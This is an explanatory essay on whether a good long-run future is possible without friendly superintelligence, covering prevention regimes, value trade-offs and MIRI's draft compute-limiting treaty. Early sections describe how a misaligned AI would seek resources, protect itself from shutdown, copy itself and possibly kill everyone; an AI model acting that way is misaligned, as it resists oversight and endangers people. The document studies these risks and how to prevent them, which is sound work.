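# Good long-run futures without friendly superintelligence: what could stop a dangerous one from being built

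## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet. Many of the researchers who expect one think the long-run future depends on whether it is friendly, meaning that it shares human aims, and since the early 2000s some have worked on how to make sure it does. Donald Hobson asked readers of LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of this debate, whether anyone knew of a good long-term future that does not involve a friendly superintelligence.

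Hobson used "long-term" to mean a billion years or more, but expected the world to settle within a few hundred years into a state that was unlikely to change much afterward. If that is right, the answer for the next billion years depends mostly on which state the world settles into.

A future counts as good if you would move into it purely for your own sake, given that a robot would take your place here and do as much good as you would have done. The robot is there so that nobody stays behind out of duty. Hobson also allowed a weaker standard, under which a future counts if you would not want someone to erase it. Both standards are low, since a future could meet either one and still fall far short of what people might have had.

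Hobson ruled out only a superintelligent agent that does whatever is friendly or moral. Hobson's example of an acceptable superintelligence was an oracle for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which would only answer questions in pure mathematics.

A plan only has to be remotely plausible, and its author may assume that a random 1% of humanity, around 80 million people, reads it and goes out of their way to help. A plan may therefore rely on someone doing a thing, but not on everyone doing it. It may rely on most people only if the thing is easy to do and explain and most people have no strong reason to refuse. This rules out the simplest answer, that humanity decides not to build superintelligence, because somebody will not go along and the plan has to cover what happens then.

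Hobson required every answer to explain two things. The first is what stops somebody from making an unfriendly superintelligence that destroys the world, such as the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into them. The second is what stops competition from gradually destroying everything of value, as rivals give up one thing they care about after another to win.

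The replies were short, and one was just "No." Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, imagined a few extremely intelligent humans, born that way or enhanced, who work out how to found a stable world government and then raise human intelligence gradually. Another reader thought the most likely outcome was a plural society in which people develop ever more capable intelligence as extensions of themselves and nobody monopolizes control.

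Dai's answer is the right kind, since a world government could in principle stop both the reckless builder and the ruinous race. Whether it succeeds depends on whether that government would be stable. The plural society sounds more attractive but does worse on the tests, because the proposal includes no account of what happens when one of those augmented people builds something dangerous. "No" may be correct, but showing that would require going through the possible safeguards and finding that each of them fails.

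### Terms, and why one machine might be enough

An aligned (or friendly) superintelligence reliably pursues what is good for people, or what they would want on reflection. An unfriendly (or misaligned) one has aims that conflict with human survival or flourishing, whether or not it is hostile. A prevention regime is any lasting arrangement of laws, states, machines or institutions that keeps people from building the unfriendly kind. One candidate is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent threats to its own authority. Dai's world government, a global dictatorship and a machine in charge of the planet would all be singletons. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. These operations take chips and electricity, which inspectors can look for more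 easily than they can look for new ideas.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out the usual argument that a machine could be dangerous merely because it has the wrong aims. The paper uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a machine that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the machine off. A capable system with nearly any goal therefore has reason to gather resources, protect itself, copy itself and improve itself, and it has no reason to spare the people in its way unless its goal happens to include them. People need the same matter and energy, so a machine strong enough to win a contest over those resources is as deadly if it is indifferent to people as if it hates them.

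The danger could come from anywhere because software spreads. An AGI may cost a fortune to develop but very little to copy, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the number or ability of AGIs could jump suddenly, for example if they became good enough to improve their own software quickly. A well-behaved AI in one country does not by itself stop a badly behaved one in another. The argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody could contain the rogue. If ability rises gradually and many systems of similar strength exist, a rogue starts out badly outnumbered, though numbers may not help against every kind of attack. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) points out that a dangerous AI could act locally and kill everyone quickly, with an engineered virus or a very large cobalt bomb. One machine might therefore be enough to kill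 everyone. Nobody has shown that it would be, and a prevention regime has to work without knowing.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI has already overtaken people at some very hard intellectual work. It has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes disarray among mathematicians as a result. But for Hobson's question, it matters more that AI now does much of the laboratories' work in building the next AI.

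Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The length of task that AI models could reliably finish alone was doubling about every four months. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. According to September figures in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taking some part in more than 90% of it.

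The fullest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They thought most of the speed-up came from AI itself, and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. That should worry anyone who hopes to hold back superintelligence by tracking chips. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

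Forecasts changed immediately. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on METR's estimate more than on any other source. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AIs. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be close to superintelligence as defined above, though it could beat the best experts without greatly exceeding them.

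These dates are a poor guide to when superintelligence might arrive, because the forecast has moved by years within months. Less than a year earlier, the same group had put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. As recently as August 2026, even the most aggressive distribution in their model gave less than a 4% chance of the AI-driven acceleration they now infer from METR's work. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Their forecast is still a good reason to ask whether people could have a given prevention regime running within a few years. Some regimes would take longer, such as one that relies on genetically enhanced children, who would have to grow up first.

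### Four families of global solution

Turchin and colleagues first separate local solutions from global ones. A local solution makes one particular AI safe, by giving it good aims or confining it to a "box" with little access to the world. A global solution deals with any AI that anyone on Earth might build. Most work on AI safety is local. A local solution needs some further mechanism to protect everybody, such as a treaty that obliges every developer to adopt it, or a first AI that becomes a singleton and allows no others. Turchin and colleagues then sort the global solutions mainly by how many AIs there will eventually be.

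In the "no AI" family of proposals, people never build dangerous AI. Governments ban it or restrict something scarce that it needs, such as chips (the paper counts around 200 chip factories in the world), or somebody destroys the means of making it. Turchin and colleagues reject these approaches as unethical, because people would forgo the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build it is too strong. They also think an agency able to enforce a ban would amount to a world government. Yet they class a world that never gets advanced AI as acceptable on their own five-step scale of outcomes, which runs from one surviving human to unimaginable good. They wrote in 2019 that not many people argued for a global ban, but more people do now.

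In the "one AI" family, the first powerful AI stops any others from being built. Hobson has already excluded the version where that AI is a benevolent superintelligence. The remaining version is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that does not improve itself, has access to worldwide surveillance, and controls a large force of robots.

The "many AIs" family relies on AIs that police one another. Together they would be far more intelligent than any single rogue AI and would stop it from growing. Turchin and colleagues hope that AIs with different goals would find it worthwhile to bargain rather than fight, but leave open whether such a balance would last, break down into war or give way to the dictatorship of one AI.

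In the last family, humans become part of the AI. People add implants, alter their genes, or become whole brain emulations, which are computer models of particular brains, detailed enough to think as those people do. This is attractive because the powerful mind is already a person, so nobody has to align a separate agent. But that person may still have terrible aims. A purely artificial system could also appear later and surpass these human-based minds, a problem Bostrom calls the "second transition", so Turchin and colleagues conclude that this family needs AI police as well.

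A ban needs an enforcer, a Nanny AI is one, a balance of AIs has to produce one, and a society of enhanced people must create one to stay in charge. The families differ over who does the watching and how intelligent the watcher has to be. None of them avoids Hobson's test about the reckless builder by eliminating such builders.

### A substitute or a delay

Sotala and Yampolskiy's earlier survey covers the same ground and groups proposals by where the restraint sits: in society, in external constraints on the machine, or in the machine's own design. Turchin and colleagues count most of these proposals as local. The survey is most useful for Hobson's question because it separates medium-term proposals from long-term ones. For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favour regulation, merging with machines, confinement, "oracle" AI that only answers questions, and motivational weaknesses that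 designers build in on purpose. For the long term, they favour only machines that learn human values and machines with human-like architectures. Both long-term approaches try to make the AI itself safe, while regulation, confinement and oracles are interim measures.

A delay holds off unfriendly superintelligence until somebody can build a friendly one, while a substitute holds it off permanently without a friendly one. Only a substitute answers Hobson, because a successful delay ends in the kind of future that Hobson set aside.

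Most proposals are for delays of very different lengths, after which someone would still go ahead. Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny to keep things under control while humanity worked out how to create a good superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put off the main training run for the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, since the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

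OpenAI's position is harder to classify. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, the company calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. That alone would be a form of delay. But OpenAI also holds that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future. Taken literally, this makes permanent abstention the fallback if control never becomes possible. Hobson's rule about not relying on everyone applies here, because this is one company's statement of intent, with no mechanism for holding anyone else to it.

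The two kinds of plan have to meet very different standards. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year has about an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, which might be well worth having if 20 years were enough to solve alignment. Over a billion years, the same ban is practically certain to fail. A substitute must also give people good lives, whereas people may put up with a lot of surveillance and lost progress for a couple of decades if they expect something better afterwards.

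But a delay relies on someone solving alignment before time runs out. If nobody does, the people in charge can let the delay lapse and accept the risk, or try to make it permanent with institutions that nobody designed to last.

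## Would a future without superintelligence be good enough?

Anyone who makes a delay permanent makes that choice for everyone who comes later, so it matters how good a world without superintelligence could be. A future can pass Hobson's test and still give up nearly everything a friendly superintelligence might have brought. Even some of the people most afraid of superintelligence think forgoing it forever would be a disaster.

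### What people could have without it

In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg lists what physics seems to allow. Ordinary people could live at least as well as people in rich countries do today, and probably far better, with much better health and much longer lives. Humanity could last on Earth, with nature roughly as it is now, for about a billion years, until the biosphere fails. The solar system could hold at least 10 trillion people, the Milky Way at least 10²⁹, and a civilization spread over many galaxies at least 10³⁸.

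Little on the list requires superintelligence by definition. Sandberg describes eight kinds of good future, and AI comes up in only one, a future of "deep thought". There, AI is one way to pursue science and philosophy beyond anything people can now conceive. In Sandberg's "modest futures", people live idyllic lives with meaningful relationships, perhaps in a nearly just society, and never do anything very strange. Most people would probably move into that world for their own sake, so it meets Hobson's standard.

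Sandberg calls these things possible but not necessarily easy, and it is unclear whether people of ordinary intelligence could manage the larger ones. Sandberg also imagines a trade in which people who like the modest life keep Earth and expansionists take what lies beyond it. That trade might not work, because even one distant colony could endanger Earth by building an unfriendly superintelligence.

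### Soares's case against giving it up

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide. Yet in 2022 Soares argued that never building superintelligence would be a huge tragedy. He graded futures by how much value they get out of the part of the universe that Earth's descendants could reach, and gave rough odds for each grade. The odds below assume that people never develop advanced AI, never radically increase their own intelligence, and never meet hostile aliens.

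| Grade | Meaning | Soares's odds | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilizations | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
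| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0% |

The top two grades together get 82%, but this future can still be called a tragedy because weak utopia covers an enormous range. Soares expects a future without superintelligence to be orders of magnitude worse than one with a fully aligned superintelligence, though it could still be glorious by present standards. On this view, working out what the future should look like is a hard problem, and human minds, which can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, are poorly suited to it. Very large numbers of people might eventually do a decent amount of the work if they collaborated well and were willing to go very slowly.

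These odds do not apply to a prevention regime. To make the scenario possible, Soares had to suppose that we live in a simulation whose operators keep blocking the technology; otherwise, he would have assumed that humanity had collapsed into a permanent dictatorship opposed to it. The 82% also depends on people always being free to leave and try a new way of life when the old institutions decay. Without that freedom, Soares thinks there is a big chance that humanity gets stuck in a bad state. But a prevention regime has to stop the people who leave from building superintelligence, so it may have to restrict that freedom.

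Soares also gives 4 to 1 odds that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually lose control of its part of the universe to aliens: a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that people stay in charge. The argument is that humans appeared fairly early in the history of the universe, which is some evidence that other intelligent life exists, probably more than 100 million light-years away. If intelligent life were very rare, it could have appeared at any time. If it is common, expansionist civilizations will eventually claim all the resources, and new species can arise only before then.

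That is a long chain of guesses based on a single example, and Soares rates the evidence as weak to moderate. It would still matter for Hobson's question, because the meeting could happen within the next billion years. People would have a very long time to prepare, and they might decide to build superintelligence after all, which would make the ban a long delay.

### Lives forgone, and permanent stagnation

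In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many future lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If future people could live as minds running on computers, each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. A more cautious estimate, which assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star, is still more than 10 trillion lives lost per second.

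A steady population of 10 billion people on Earth, each living 100 years, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. At the cautious rate, that many potential lives in the supercluster are forgone in under three hours.

These figures measure what humanity would lose by never settling other star systems. The cautious estimate assumes only that people live around other stars, which they could do without superintelligence, and a civilization that got there slowly would lose little. The future behind the larger estimate would be harder to achieve under a prevention regime because it includes minds that run on computers, and a regime that restricts computing power might have to restrict those minds too.

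Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. If the future lasts at least a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. A 20-year ban is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by as little as two millionths of a percentage point.

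This is a strong argument for a long delay, but it doesn't support a permanent ban. Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He later named one outcome of the second kind "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. A peaceful Earth that lasted a billion years could count as an existential catastrophe under this definition.

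That label can mislead, because nobody in such a world has to be worse off than people are today, and most of the loss is that possible future people never exist. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal whether those people exist should accept Bostrom's classification, but someone who cares mainly about how well actual people live can reasonably reject it, even if they regret that actual people miss out on better lives.

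### Survival may secure only a little

A future with superintelligence could also fall far short of the best feasible one. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of getting through this century without extinction or permanent loss of control at more than 80%, but he expects a surviving humanity to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If these figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%).

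The figure is low because many things have to go right. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live happily, nearly free to do as they like, in a peaceful world with thriving nature. They argue that even this world could lose most of the possible value through a mistake its people never notice. The inhabitants might treat digital minds badly, misjudge what makes a life go well, or ban some of the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. A permanent ban on superintelligence could be a mistake of that last kind.

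Their toy model shows how one mistake can do so much damage. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.03 on the fifth is worth about 0.02. These low values result mostly from multiplying the factors. If the factors were added, a single failure would lower the total by at most a fifth of its maximum.

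If MacAskill is right, a world without superintelligence should be compared with what superintelligence would probably bring, rather than the best it could bring. On the illustrative numbers, building superintelligence has an expected value of 80% × 10%, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. A permanent ban would be better only if it secured more than 8%. Whether a modest world could do so depends mostly on how value grows with size.

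### A safe Earth against a gamble on the stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble between extinction, which is worth 0, and the best feasible future, which is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the two. The same method works for comparing a safe world with a risky one.

Suppose the safe choice is certain to give 10 billion people good lives on Earth for a billion years. The gamble is to build superintelligence. If it succeeds, one of Sandberg's larger populations lives equally good lives for the same billion years. If it fails, everyone dies. If V is the value of a population and p is the probability of success, the gamble is better when p × V(success) > V(Earth), which means p > V(Earth) / V(success).

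If value is proportional to population, V is the number of people. If value levels off as population grows, one possible form is V(n) = n / (n + k), where n is the population. This rises towards 1, and k is the population at which it equals 1/2. If k is small, a world with a modest population already has most of the possible value. The table gives the probability of success above which the gamble is better.

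| If the gamble succeeds | Value proportional to population | Levels off, k = 1 trillion | Levels off, k = 10 billion | Levels off, k = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion people (solar system) | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 10²⁹ people (Milky Way) | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1.0% | 50% | 91% |
| 10³⁸ people (many galaxies) | 1 in 10²⁸ | 1.0% | 50% | 91% |

If a future's value is proportional to its size, almost any chance of a vast future justifies gambling on superintelligence. If value levels off as a civilization grows, a billion galaxies are hardly better than one solar system. Whether the gamble is worthwhile then depends on how much of the possible value an Earth-sized population already has, which nobody knows how to measure.

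Many people will find the proportional column absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this problem by comparing a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better. They add that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, for instance because it is wrong to impose huge risks on other people.

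Even so, they think that levelling off rarely makes the modest future good enough. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, then humanity's contribution is such a small step along the curve that value is proportional again for practical purposes. If the limit instead applies only to the difference that humanity makes, and good and bad things count separately, each on its own curve, then a large future can miss most of its value when as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something bad. Subtracting the bad from the good first avoids this, but then adding one small utopia to a universe where good and bad exactly cancel could turn it from worthless to near-best.

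The example above has nothing bad in it, so the last two problems don't arise. They are serious objections to levelling off, but they don't make it easier to accept trading a good world for a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of a bigger one. Someone unsure which measure is right has a good reason to avoid any irreversible choice. MacAskill likewise wants society to keep many futures open, which favours a long delay over both a permanent ban and an early gamble.

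Forgoing superintelligence is also risky, because war or pandemics could still destroy the Earth. If a world without superintelligence had only a 50% chance of lasting, and were worth nothing otherwise, every number in the table would halve.

### What people alive today stand to gain

Most people do not judge policies by their effect on 10³⁸ possible descendants, so they might prefer a safe, modest world for themselves and their children. But Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh safety against speed, because people die of old age while they wait for better technology. About 170,000 people now die every day from all causes.

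*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out this trade-off for people now living, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence now has a probability x of immediately killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

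The limit rises to 98.6% if life afterwards is also twice as good. It falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years and does not otherwise improve life. So the 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about ageing.

Expected years of life are also the same whether superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, or is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, which suggests that life expectancy leaves out much of what people care about when they face such a risk.

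People may also care less about distant years. If they discount the future at 3% a year, the limit is about 44% with Bostrom's inputs. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first without discounting and then with a 3% discount rate.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
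|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / never launch | Launch now / never launch |
| 1% | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / 29 years | 14 years / 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11 years | 16 years / 17 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.8 years / 4.9 years |

Waiting is worth most when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, most people die during the wait. "Never" is the best choice only when the risk is high and no amount of work reduces it. Without discounting the future, even a 95% risk is not high enough to justify "never". A permanent ban therefore makes sense for people now living only if alignment turns out to be hopeless and they care more about the next few decades than about the centuries after.

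A more elaborate version of the model assumes that safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study. The best plan is then usually to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Clark (2026), in the February newsletter *Import AI 445*, summed this up as pausing, if at all, at the very end of the exponential. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are right, that end is close, and the most relevant of Bostrom's scenarios are those where the technology is already available. There, the best pause is about 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

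These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. The acceptable risk can range from a few percent to 97%, depending on whom a model includes and what it assumes about them.

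*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has met strong opposition. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and doubts he will reach 65 without an AI catastrophe. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied to the point about children that people also love their parents, who cannot wait as long, so the two concerns roughly cancel. His reply does not address the wish for the world to continue, and that wish is probably why many people would refuse a gamble that raises their own life expectancy.

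Bostrom does not claim that the models determine what governments should do, and he warns that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

The case for taking the risk would weaken if people could get the medicine another way. The physicist Anthony Aguirre claims that AI tools could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence. If these tools could provide all 1,400 years of life, and the life were equally good, people alive today would have no reason to accept any extra risk. If the tools instead raised the remaining lifespan from 40 years to 200, an immediate launch would still be worthwhile under Bostrom's formula at any risk up to 86%, without discounting. With a 3% discount rate, the limit would drop to about 12%.

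## Could laws and treaties stop superintelligence from being built?

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty and gave their reasons for each article. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

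The draft has no expiry date, but it is meant to delay superintelligence rather than ban it permanently, because the last stage of the plan is the "safe implementation of superintelligence". The draft is still a good guide to what a permanent ban would involve, since such a ban would need much the same limits, inspectors and penalties.

### How the ban would work

The United States and China would stop first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two could probably get nearly every other country to join by offering members security and access to AI chips and sanctioning countries that refused. They would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council would coordinate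 inspections and adjust the limits.

The main limits apply to training compute. Nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show the technical body their code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, because anyone can already download many of them and nobody can recall them.

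Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute, a rough proxy that inspectors can count. They put the ceiling a little below the compute used for the leading models of August 2025, because better algorithms would make later models more capable at the same compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

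Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) in one place or one network would have to keep the chips at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Some owners might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, but they would still own them. To find undeclared chips, governments would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians and sting operations.

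Governments have to find existing chips as well as register new ones. Registering only new chips would be easier, and they will soon outnumber the old ones, but a secret project could run on old chips if it got enough of them, even if they were a small share of the world's stock. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan could take part without signing the treaty, since it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

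Chips at the declared sites could keep running existing models under continuous monitoring. If inspectors could not tell whether the chips were also training new models, the operator would have to switch them off.

Limits on compute would not be enough if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. A different approach to AI might need far less compute. The agreement would therefore ban or monitor research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that spreads training across many sites, or that improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

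A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. A member could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues admit penalties may not be enough. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

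### Costs and weak points

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would have major drawbacks. People would forgo useful AI abilities, the US would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny.

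They also concede that the plan might not work. Because it lets countries keep their chips, a country that decided to break the agreement could move quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. They also say the plan relies on AI continuing to need a lot of compute, and they saw early signs in 2025 that this was changing.

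The rule for approving inspections could badly weaken enforcement. A country that suspects a hidden data centre can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. At first the council's only members are the US and China, so either could block any inspection on its own soil. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces this with a council of 15 members that approves inspections by majority vote. No single country could then block an inspection, but a great power may be less willing to sign a treaty that lets others outvote it.

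The draft is also out of date in one respect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing AIs would not bring superintelligence much closer, because the AIs were not capable enough. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control what models do as well as how developers train them, which would be more invasive. Claude already does much of that work at Anthropic. A treaty that let such models run would have to check constantly that none of them was doing banned research, and Scher and colleagues did not know how hard that would be. The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 still describes the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today", a claim that was easier to defend in 2025.

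### Why sixteen chips?

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job uses perhaps half of that. The largest cluster that nobody monitors can therefore do:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 50% = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

At that speed, it reaches the monitoring line of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so an owner could cross that line secretly. A forbidden run, at 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about four years. Scher and colleagues get about one week and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

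The table repeats the slower calculation for other clusters and adds the authors' target dates for registering them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |
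| 1 | 8 months | 63 years | Never |

Even at the faster speed, clusters of 16 to 10,000 chips would barely have time to finish a forbidden run before their target date. But the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while this timetable allows two years for the smallest. Two years is more believable, because the authors think clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find.

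The 16-chip limit is weaker against people who retrain an existing model, because they would reach the 10²³ FLOP ceiling in less than five months on an unmonitored cluster. It is also weak against people who combine clusters. A hundred groups of 16 chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. Training over ordinary internet connections is much less efficient than that today, and the agreement bans research on improving it to keep it that way.

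### Checking that everyone complies

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and divided the work into three tasks for inspectors: making sure that declared chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips go to declared sites, and that nobody has hidden any old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain feasible even if dangerous AI comes to need much less compute, while the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first.

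Inspectors could make large-scale training on declared chips impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Ordinary use would be almost unaffected, because running finished models requires hardly any communication between groups, whereas training requires them to keep exchanging updates to the model. Inspectors could also have the owner declare what the chips did, then repeat a random part of the work elsewhere to see whether the results match.

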